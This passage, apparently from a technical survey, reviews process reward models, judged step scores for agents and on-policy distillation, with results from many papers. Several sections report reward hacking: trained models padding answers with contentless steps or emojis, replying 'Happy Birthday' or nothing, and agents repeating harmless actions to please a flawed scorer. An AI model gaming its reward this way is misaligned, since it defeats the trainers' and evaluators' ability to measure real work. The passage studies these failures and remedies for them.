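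The score here depends on the completer's ability, including its ability to recover from mistakes, rather than on a person's view of how to solve the problem. Suppose a solution to the chessboard question begins by saying that White has 12 pieces, which is true of draughts. Most continuations use that number and answer 3/16, but in 30 per cent of them the completer lists the pieces, finds 16 and answers 1/4. The soft label for the false step then averages 0.3. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight continuations succeeds. All eight fail with probability $0.7^8$, so the false step is labelled correct 94 per cent of the time. If a valid first step in a hard problem leads the completer to the right answer only 5 per cent of the time, its soft label averages 0.05 and its hard label is 0 about two thirds of the time.

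Both sets of labels are poor evidence of whether a step is valid, but the soft labels are fair estimates of this completer's chances of reaching the correct answer. Sampling more continuations makes the soft labels more precise but makes the hard label more likely to pass the false step. With four continuations, the false step would have passed 76 per cent of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared hard labels with human judgments of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Agreement was 86 per cent with four continuations and fell as the number grew, apparently because more wrong steps passed.

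The labels are good enough to be useful. In *Math-Shepherd*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the PRM's scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while training it on an ORM's scores raised it to 31.3. Step scores account for only a small part of OmegaPRM's main result, an increase from 51 to 69.4 per cent on the 500 MATH problems. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2 per cent, and weighting the votes by the step scores added about two points.

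### Progress as measured by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step scores should serve final success, not validity, because a model may need trivial or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They reward progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from before a step to after it, which is the step's advantage. Measuring it under the model in training would add nothing, since outcome training already uses that advantage. They therefore measure it under a separate policy $\mu$, the "prover", and credit each step with

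$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the prover's influence.

The strongest available prover is often a bad choice. One family of provers makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any is right, so if the model succeeds with probability $p$ on a single attempt, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose that on an easier problem the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time after a good step and 20 per cent after a bad one, and that on a harder problem these figures are 5 and 1 per cent. The entries below show how much each prover's chance of success differs between the good step and the bad one.

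| | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Harder problem | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The best-of-32 prover recovers from almost any bad step on the easier problem, so its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. On the harder problem, a single attempt nearly always fails, whichever step it continues from. In the experiments, which used the scores to guide a search for solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked best for a 2-billion-parameter model, and a 27-billion-parameter model improved more with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

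Setlur and colleagues also trained models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on these rewards. The models' accuracy on MATH was more than 6 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and they matched outcome training with about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter one, so the overseer was weaker than one of the models it helped train. Its rewards may help partly because a promising step earns credit even when the rest of the solution fails, so the model keeps trying such steps.

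The learner can still pick up the prover's weaknesses. The second term credits each step only with its own advantage, so the prover's errors need not cancel over a run. In the earlier example, $\mu$ didn't know how to use b. A learner that does know would compare 1 for going to b with $2/3 + \alpha/2$ for going to c, and would wrongly prefer c if $\alpha$ were above 2/3. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* accounts for this by limiting how much the prover and learner can disagree about which steps are better.

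### Scores implied by an outcome-trained model

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores from a model that has seen only final outcomes. The method starts with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$, so that the log-ratio of the probabilities the two give to a whole solution $y$ predicts whether the answer is right. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the log-ratio splits into one term per step:

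$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term is a step score. If training has raised a step's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the step's score is log 1.5, or +0.41. If training has halved the probability, the score is −0.69.

These implicit PRMs are trained without anyone judging individual steps. But training checks only the total of the step rewards, and many different splits can give the same total. Jia and colleagues showed that step rewards can be recovered from totals when runs share states, but solutions with different openings never share states. The implicit PRMs beat their baselines on MATH in final accuracy. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further gain, perhaps because those labels also come from final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit"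 more broadly, to include methods that label steps by whether the final answer was right.

### Asking a general model

The easiest way to get a new kind of step score is to prompt an existing model with a description of it. The score reflects both what the model learned about the task in training and the beliefs of the person who wrote the prompt.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. After each run, they tell it whether the run succeeded and ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task. They then subtract the average score for the same task from each step's score and add the difference to GRPO's usual advantage. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters this way on two tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, its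 success rate rose from 66.3 per cent with GRPO alone to 90.0 per cent. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it rose from 59.1 to 72.2 per cent.

The ALFWorld question contains part of a plan, in the form of an instruction to the scoring model to count useful new moves as progress, but not needless returns to places the agent has already searched. When the researchers reworded the question to credit returns to known places, success stayed about the same in familiar rooms but fell from 82.9 to 77.1 per cent in new ones. They ran each version only once, so the drop may be due to chance.

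In WebShop, sensible step scores at first trained the agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent buys the wrong products, so its purchases scored low while its searches scored high. All scores were compared with a single average, which made buying look like a bad kind of action. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases. They note that their credit counts only the current step and isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy the agent learns. Two benchmarks and one small model are too little evidence for the claim in the paper's title, but the gains are large.

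### How well the scorers find errors

Several benchmarks test step scorers directly. In ProcessBench, the scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The problems range from grade-school to olympiad level. Performance is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, which penalises a scorer that approves or rejects everything. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, contrasts ProcessBench with PRMBench, whose error types cover simplicity as well as soundness, so a valid step can still count as an error.

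In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They tested the models on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*'s rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
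| The Qwen team's rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| The same solutions, judged by a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, and it used the least data. The one trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels was the best at choosing solutions, though none of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in rankings to the choosing test, which checks only final answers. A PRM therefore loses points on that test when it correctly marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

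Human labels had the largest advantage on the two hardest of the four problem sets. On one of them, Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted only 54 per cent of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on PRM800K accepted 86 per cent. We would expect this if the completer often fails to solve the problem from valid steps. On grade-school problems, where completers rarely fail, the rollout labels did better than human labels.

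An outcome reward can't detect solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and most PRMs usually missed them too. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 3.8 per cent of these solutions, the one trained on human labels in 38.2 per cent, and the Qwen team's best PRM in 58.1 per cent. The Qwen PRM was trained only on solutions where rollouts and a judging model agreed on the position of the error. In an earlier test, this filter kept about 40 per cent of the data.

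That PRM scored 78.3 overall on ProcessBench. Among general models given only a prompt, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.9. Two implicit PRMs scored about 31, partly because they marked most of the correct solutions as containing errors. These figures are from January 2025, and the models are no longer current.

ProcessBench measures validity, so a PRM's score on it, high or low, doesn't show how well the PRM predicts success. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) tested a Qwen model with its associated PRM on 23 problems. The PRM estimated the value of partial solutions poorly, and its scores became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. The case study is small, and a PRM that learned to judge validity wouldn't necessarily predict success well.

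### When an error shows up late

Even a careful judge can blame the wrong step. In a medical case, a model might settle on the wrong diagnosis early, then make true statements about that disease until one contradicts a test result. A judge who reads the steps in order may object only at the contradiction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this can happen to any checker that judges each step only by what came before it, though they don't measure how often it does. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next, then rewrites the suspect steps to see whether the conflict goes away.

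The benefit seems to grow with how far an error can spread. On an arithmetic puzzle with two levels, a forward checker scored 99.4 per cent and the new method 98.4. With eight levels, the new method scored 56.5 per cent and the forward checker 46.6. On medical reasoning with planted errors, the new method located 40.0 per cent of the errors with one of the four models tested, compared with 27.6 per cent for the forward checker, but it also raised more false alarms.

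When a PRM learns from labels up to the first error, a late label teaches it to approve of the kind of step that caused the failure. If the diagnosis went wrong at step 3 and the labeller objects at step 7, steps 3 to 6 all get positive labels. Rollouts would usually catch this error, because few continuations from step 3 reach the right answer. But rollouts miss errors that the completer can repair, which a careful reader would notice. These different weaknesses may help explain why the Qwen team could train a PRM on only the solutions where the two methods agreed, less than half of its data, and have it find errors about as well as one trained on all the data with the judge's labels.

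## What step rewards do when a language model is trained on them

A process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, can be good at choosing among finished solutions and still badly damage a model trained on its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to pick one of 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH set. It picked a correct solution 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximise the sum of the same PRM's step scores. Training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before training.

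*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that PRMs often beat outcome models at selecting answers to multi-step problems, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards can do better there, and training with PRMs may lead to severe reward hacking.

### Why choosing is easier than training

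A scorer's mistakes matter only if the model writes answers that trigger them. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has some empty pattern that the scorer rates very highly. When the scorer is used to choose among 1,024 answers, the pattern will turn up on about 1 per cent of questions, but this doesn't change the model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues sampled 512 answers per update, so such an answer would appear about once in the first 200 updates of their training. That update would make the pattern more likely, so the next example would appear sooner.

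Selection and training also combine the step scores differently. To select a solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities in each one, and other researchers take the lowest score. An extra step with a score of 0.9 lowers the product by a tenth and can't raise the minimum, but it adds 0.9 to the sum used in training.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a PRM whose labels came from rollouts. A right final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, which was at most 1. A wrong solution with ten steps scored at 0.9 each therefore earns 9 points, more than the 8.6 for a correct solution with four such steps.

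The model soon learned to collect reward by adding steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but each still added to the total. The whole answer earned 146.42 points, which takes more than 140 steps. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9 to 11.2 per cent. Training with the outcome reward alone raised it to 30.6 per cent.

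As with the robot frog, mostly positive feedback made carrying on worth more than finishing.

Some obvious fixes don't work. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, kept accuracy at 29.7 per cent in the second pass through the data, but accuracy had fallen to 12.4 per cent by the fifth. Gao and colleagues also tried dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. In tests on artificial solutions, both methods could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times.

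### Clipping and differencing

Their own first remedy, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Here $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. With $\eta$ at 0.9, a step that scores 0.93 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.78. Step rewards are never positive, so padding can't raise the total. Knox and Stone's objection to all-negative feedback matters less here, because the 5 points for a right answer give the model a reason to finish properly.

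The second remedy, differencing, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. In a solution of $K$ steps, step $K-1$ keeps its full score and the last step gets only the outcome reward. Most of the scores then cancel in a telescoping sum, as in potential-based shaping, but one remains. From step $k$ onward, the rewards add up to

$$p_k + 5C$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A long tail of padding therefore no longer raises the return of the steps before it.

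This differs from potential-based shaping because the remaining score depends on the action itself, not just on the state before it. In effect, training credits each step with its own PRM score and the final outcome, but not with the PRM scores of later steps. Suppose the PRM gives a familiar method 0.9 and a sound but unfamiliar one 0.4. Since a right answer earns 5, the unfamiliar method has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points to make up the 0.5 difference and be favored in training.

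Differencing also leaves the model a small incentive to add unnecessary steps. The last step receives no reward beyond the outcome, so writing one more step with a score of 0.9 looks 0.9 points better than stopping. Clipping the scores before differencing removes this incentive, because no clipped score is above zero.

Gao and colleagues got their best result by combining clipping and differencing. Accuracy was 30.3 per cent with clipping, 30.7 with differencing and 31.4 with both, against 30.6 with the outcome reward alone. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination changed accuracy by less than a point when the model always wrote its most likely next token, and accuracy fell for one model. With randomly sampled answers, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, lists both techniques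 as protection against repetition and excessive length. Here they mostly provided that protection, which made the step scores safe to use but improved accuracy little.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. A step's return is the lowest score from that step to the end, and any step after the worst one gets zero. They call the method PURE. In practice it is a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results as usual. The weight for step $i$ is

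$$\frac{e^{-p_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-p_j/T}}$$

and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step counts.

The example is a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, the other six carry it out, and the final answer is wrong. The table uses $T = 1$.

| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on | Weighted sum from here on |
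|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. Plain summing still makes the planning more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the model learns to plan without ever solving anything. The weighted version lowers the probability of every step, as an outcome reward would for a wrong answer, and lowers it most at step 5, where the first mistake is.

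With this change, the PRM that had made training fail became a usable reward. A model trained only on its scores, without the true answers, averaged 49.3 per cent on the five benchmarks, against 48.3 for a model trained on checked answers. The larger gain was in speed, as training with the PRM reached the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems in about 30 per cent as many updates.

But by update 270, the model trained only on PRM scores was exploiting another weakness by answering questions with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step in order, without information about whether more steps follow, so it rated these responses as harmless openings. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

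Supplying true answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this, and the average rose to 53.3 per cent. But nearly all of the five-point lead over outcome training comes from one benchmark of 40 competition problems, where the combined method solved 33 and outcome training solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0 per cent and outcome training 45.3. The combined method also led by about three or four points on two other base models, where the gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

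Two further failures came from details of the training set-up. When the researchers compared each step with the average step in the group, answers with many steps scored worse, so the model learned to write everything as a single very long step, leaving the PRM no separate steps to score. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted because they still ended in the right number, and training collapsed within five updates.

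### DeepSeek's objections, and what has changed

DeepSeek had given up on PRMs by January 2025, when its report on R1 listed them among the attempts that had failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping that reward model up to date requires its own retraining pipeline.

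These objections are weaker for agents than for a single long answer. An agent's turn ends when the environment responds, so the boundaries between steps are clear. A judge can wait until the run is over and see what each turn led to. A program can check some things, such as whether a command crashed.

The claim that hacking is inevitable fits the results when the PRM was the only reward. Combining step scores with checked outcomes has worked better, and this can be done in several ways. A grader that reads a whole proof before scoring it would detect that nothing follows "Happy Birthday". Counting step scores only when the final answer is right would also give such a response no reward. But that rule doesn't prevent padding in correct solutions, where ten extra steps scored at 0.9 each still add 9 points unless the sum is bounded. It also discards what a model could learn from step scores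 on failed runs, which may be where those scores help agents most.

### Judged steps in agents

In the study by Fan and colleagues, every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups of runs on ALFWorld, the game of household chores, and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop, the simulated shop. The model being trained learns nothing about the task from outcome rewards in such groups, but the judging model still scored turns that opened a fridge or picked up the right object higher than turns that did nothing.

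Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, used the same commercial judging model, JEV, on the same two tasks. They subtracted the group's average score from each turn's score and added half the difference to GRPO's advantage. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, trained larger models to operate simulated apps and to do office, technical and analytical work. The table gives success rates, except in the *ProCAP* rows, which give the average of four benchmark measures.

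| Study | Model size | Task | Outcome reward only | With judged steps | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 66.3% | 90.0% | Own runs, three per method |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5B | WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% | Own runs, two against three |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 82.9% | Another paper |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5B | WebShop | 56.8% | 71.4% | Another paper |
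| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 83.8% | Another paper |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 73.6% | Another paper |
| Zhong and colleagues | 4B | Average of four | 46.3 | 50.4 | Own runs, equal updates |
| Zhong and colleagues | 9B | Average of four | 55.2 | 65.1 | Own runs, equal updates |

The comparison by Fan and colleagues is the best controlled. On ALFWorld, all methods trained on the same games in the same order for 150 rounds. The judge cost less than $20 per run, and the runs with judged steps finished sooner than the others because the agent needed fewer turns. On WebShop, most of the test goals also appear in training, which complicates the results. On a split with no overlap between training and test goals, success rose from 69.2 to 77.0 per cent, in one run per method.

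Liu, Zhu and colleagues took their baseline from published results and used three seeds to repeat the evaluation, but not the training. Baselines can vary between studies. On ALFWorld, the borrowed figure is 72.8 per cent, while Fan and colleagues got 66.3 per cent for a model of the same size when they ran GRPO themselves and tested it on their own set of episodes. The 6.5-point difference is more than half of the 10-point gain that Liu, Zhu and colleagues report for the small model. Baseline variation is less likely to explain their 15-point gain on WebShop, where the borrowed baseline is only about two points lower than Fan and colleagues' figure.

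Much of the improvement over GRPO doesn't require a judge. GiGPO computes step credit entirely from final outcomes, by comparing actions that different runs took from the same state. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, it reached 86.3 per cent on ALFWorld, 20 points above GRPO and less than 4 below GRPO with judged steps. Judged steps had a larger advantage over GiGPO in unfamiliar rooms (92.9 against 86.6 per cent) and on WebShop (72.2 against 66.1). So most of the gain on familiar ALFWorld rooms seems to come from having any sensible credit for individual steps, and a smaller part from the judge's assessments.

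Some of these results show how quickly a method learns. On ALFWorld, GRPO with judged steps reached 80 per cent after 70 rounds of training and GiGPO after 120, while GRPO alone hadn't reached it after 150. The final figures show which method was ahead when training stopped, but GRPO alone might have kept improving.

### Scores that a program can check

Zhong and colleagues try to make the judge's opinion harder to exploit by splitting it into three labels. A 27-billion-parameter model labels whether each turn respects the task's requirements, uses what the run has already revealed, and makes progress. Fixed rules then turn the labels into a score. Progress adds 0.5 and misusing known information subtracts 0.6, so an agent that deletes a song from one playlist but overlooks another playlist it has already seen scores −0.1.

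Some labels cap a turn's score instead of adding or subtracting points. A turn that breaks a core requirement scores −0.9 however much progress it makes. A program also reads the environment's error messages and applies two more caps. A turn that causes an error can't score above −0.1, and one that repeats the same failed action word for word can't score above −0.5. The judge can't change these two caps, so persuasive output can't earn a positive score for a command that visibly crashed.

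Step credit didn't always help in this study. At 4 billion parameters, two rival methods scored below GRPO's average of 46.3. One, which spreads outcomes through a graph of shared states, averaged 40.5. The other, TRIAGE, has a judge assign each turn a single role, and it averaged 44.5. TRIAGE and *ProCAP* used the same judging model, so the model's ability can't explain the difference between them, but they also differed in how much of the run the judge was given and how heavily its scores counted. At 9 billion parameters, TRIAGE beat GRPO. All methods trained for 100 updates, but this comparison doesn't count the computation a 27-billion-parameter judge needs to read every turn.

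These figures measure completed tasks or points for the finished work, and the mathematics results measure correct final answers, so neither shows whether the reasoning is sound. *ProCAP* comes closest to showing this with a stricter measure on the app tasks, which counts a scenario only if the agent passes every check on every task in it. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 59.0 per cent on this measure. An agent that often succeeded by careless means would probably have gained less, but the checks still measure results.

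### What a model picks up from a flawed scorer

Fan and colleagues ran a control that comes closest, among these studies, to a deliberately bad overseer. They replaced the judge with a rule that gives a turn 0 if it is invalid, has no effect or exactly repeats an earlier turn, and 1 otherwise. Success rose at first and then fell. After 60 rounds, the agent completed 11.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1 per cent with GRPO alone and 72.1 per cent with the real judge. It had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, actions that satisfy the rule without advancing the task. The agent also received the outcome reward throughout training, which didn't correct this behaviour.

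The WebShop judge that undervalued purchases had a similar effect. In a pilot run, the number of episodes that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds.

The more weight a scorer's scores carry, the more its errors affect training. Fan and colleagues measure step scores in standard deviations, as GRPO does with outcomes. When half of all runs succeed, one standard deviation of the outcome is 50 percentage points. Suppose the judge rates a useful return to an earlier room one standard deviation below a visit to a new one. If step scores have a weight of 1, training favours returning only when it raises the chance of success by more than 50 points. A weight of 0.3 lowers that threshold to 15 points. In a single 60-round training run at each weight on ALFWorld, the lower weight did slightly better.

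The results may show this kind of error. The ALFWorld question discourages returning to places already searched, which tasks with two objects sometimes require. When Fan and colleagues added judged steps to GiGPO, success on these tasks in familiar rooms fell from 81.1 to 67.8 per cent. But the runs varied widely, and in unfamiliar rooms GRPO with judged steps beat GiGPO on these tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues provide a better test, because they first measured what their judge gets wrong. When JEV chooses the actions itself, it completes 70.8 per cent of tasks with two objects, which the agent can handle in either order. It completes only 14.7 per cent of tasks in which the agent must heat, cool or clean something before putting it away, and a typical mistake is to put a mug away without heating it.

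JEV can make the same mistake as a judge if it is given only the run up to the action it is scoring. In one run it gave 0.79 to putting an unheated mug in the cabinet and 0.20 to opening the microwave. Given the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76, so the overseer's hindsight feedback reversed the ranking from its foresight feedback.

The 1.5-billion-parameter agent still completed about 80 per cent of the tasks with a fixed order when trained on JEV's foresight scores, compared with 86.8 per cent when trained on hindsight scores. The judge's bad plan lowered the agent's success rate, but the agent didn't learn most of it, presumably because the outcome reward kept counteracting the judge's scores. The agent trained on foresight was also slower. It finished 65.5 per cent of all ALFWorld tasks within 20 actions, while the agent trained on hindsight finished 74.5 per cent. A habit of putting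 things down too early would cause this delay. The agent can always pick the mug up again, so the outcome reward hardly discourages the detour.

Hindsight was useful only when JEV was asked whether each action had helped. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also showed JEV the whole run and asked after each action whether the task would succeed. The whole run reveals the outcome, so the answer is the same for every action, and turns that achieved a subgoal scored only 0.05 more than turns that did nothing. The agent trained on these scores completed 69.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, below the borrowed GRPO figure. When they asked instead whether the action had helped, the gap was 0.36 and the agent completed 82.9 per cent.

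## Training a student on a teacher's score for every token

When a judge scores a language-model agent's steps, the agent gets one number per turn. On-policy distillation gives it one number per token, computed using a second language model, the teacher, which doesn't need to be told what a good step looks like. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, a 2011 method for learning from an expert. A learner that only copies demonstrations has no guidance once it makes a mistake that the expert never made. If it errs at a small rate $\epsilon$, its total error over $T$ steps can grow like $\epsilon T^2$, because one mistake leads to others. DAgger instead asks the expert what to do in the situations that the learner itself has reached.

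### How the scores work

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own runs. One round of training goes like this:

1. The student works on a task, writing its reasoning and actions and reading the environment's responses.
2. The teacher reads the same text. It writes nothing, but for each token of the student's it computes the probability that it would have written that token there.
3. Training takes the gap between the two models' log-probabilities as the token's score:

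$$\hat A_t = \log T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

4. The update uses these scores as GRPO uses its advantages, except that each token has its own.

Here $h_t$ is all the text before token $y_t$, $T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student wrote "take" with probability 0.2 and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.6, the score is log 3, or +1.10. If the student wrote "maybe" with probability 0.30 and the teacher's probability is 0.27, the score is only −0.11.

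On average, these updates reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{T(a \mid h)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $a$. The loss contains no reward, and the term for each token depends only on the text before it. If two runs are identical for the first ten turns, every token in those turns gets the same score in both, even if one run finishes the task on turn 12 and the other runs out of turns without finishing. This is myopic optimisation with a horizon of one token, so any information about later consequences has to come from the teacher's probabilities.

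Song and Zheng describe methods that credit each token with the gaps at later tokens as well as its own. These are still gaps between two models' probabilities, and failing the task doesn't change them.

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, worked out when such scores push the student towards more reward. It is enough for each score to match the action's advantage, apart from a positive scale $1/\beta$ and a constant for each state:

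$$\log T^*(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}A^\pi(s,a) - \log Z(s)$$

The advantage measures how good an action is if the student continues from there. If the student is equally likely to take either of two actions with advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal teacher takes the first 88 per cent of the time. This teacher is a slightly improved copy of the student and must change as the student changes. An ordinary teacher's probabilities reflect what it would write, which may not suit a student that can't continue as the teacher would. Song and Zheng mention a constructed case in which a teacher earns more reward than its student, yet moving the student a step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward.

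### A capable teacher that tolerates delay

The usual explanation for failures with agents is compounding error, in which the student's mistakes lead it into situations where the teacher is no longer reliable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) tested this explanation with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. The agent had 30 turns per task, or 15 on WebShop.

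They let the untrained student play and found the turns, from the fifth onwards, where its probabilities differed most from the teacher's. The teacher then took over at each of these turns eight times and played to the end.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student finishes from these states | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Teacher finishes after taking over | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
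| Teacher finishes test tasks from the start | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |

From states where the student went on to fail, the teacher can often still finish the task on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but seldom on WebShop. At least one of its eight attempts succeeded from 45 per cent of these states on ALFWorld, 52 per cent on ScienceWorld and 14 per cent on WebShop. These figures overstate the teacher's advantage, since the student had only one attempt, but the averages in the table don't have this problem.

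Compounding error is still part of the explanation. The teacher does worse from these states than from the start of a task, although the tasks are different and the states were chosen for disagreement. Song and Zheng also cite work in mathematics showing that a teacher continues a solution less accurately as the student's part gets longer. Zhao and Yu call compounding error an incomplete explanation, which seems right.

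Their own explanation concerns delay. They added one of the teacher's successful takeovers to its context and had it score the same student text again. Its probability for the student's hedging words, such as "maybe" and "probably", fell by 8 to 13 per cent. The fall was 6 to 17 per cent for searching words, such as "look" and "check", and 4 to 5 per cent for the rest of the student's reasoning. Without the takeover, one more look around the kitchen seems reasonable, because it keeps options open and nothing in the teacher's context shows that the run will end before the agent has done anything useful. Outcome training would give such a run a score of zero.

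After plain distillation, the student ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld test episodes and more than half of WebShop ones. On the familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, the teacher acting alone ran out of turns even more often, in 40 per cent of episodes against the student's 34 per cent. So the student had copied the teacher's typical behaviour fairly well, but the scores had not conveyed how the teacher's successful runs differed from its typical ones.

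### Repairing the scorer

Zhao and Yu's remedy, Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), leaves the student's training alone and changes the teacher beforehand:

1. The untrained student plays the training tasks, and the researchers collect up to 2,400 states where it disagrees most with the teacher.
2. The teacher takes over eight times from each state.
3. A check picks out takeovers that seem to have worked, either because several ended the same way or because a judging model approved them. The shortest of these becomes the reference for that state.
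4. The original teacher scores the rest of the student's own episode with the reference in its context. A copy of the teacher learns to give the same scores without seeing the reference.
5. The copy, now frozen, replaces the original teacher in ordinary distillation.

The loss is as myopic as before, but the scorer has learned from examples of how similar situations can end.

On ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter student completed 43.4 per cent of tasks before training, 65.8 per cent after plain distillation and 81.9 per cent after distillation from the repaired teacher. The original teacher, acting alone, completed 63.1 per cent. The repaired teacher's student took about 15 turns per episode instead of 19 and ran out of turns about half as often. R2S also beat plain distillation and three other distillation methods in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment, with one training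 run for each.

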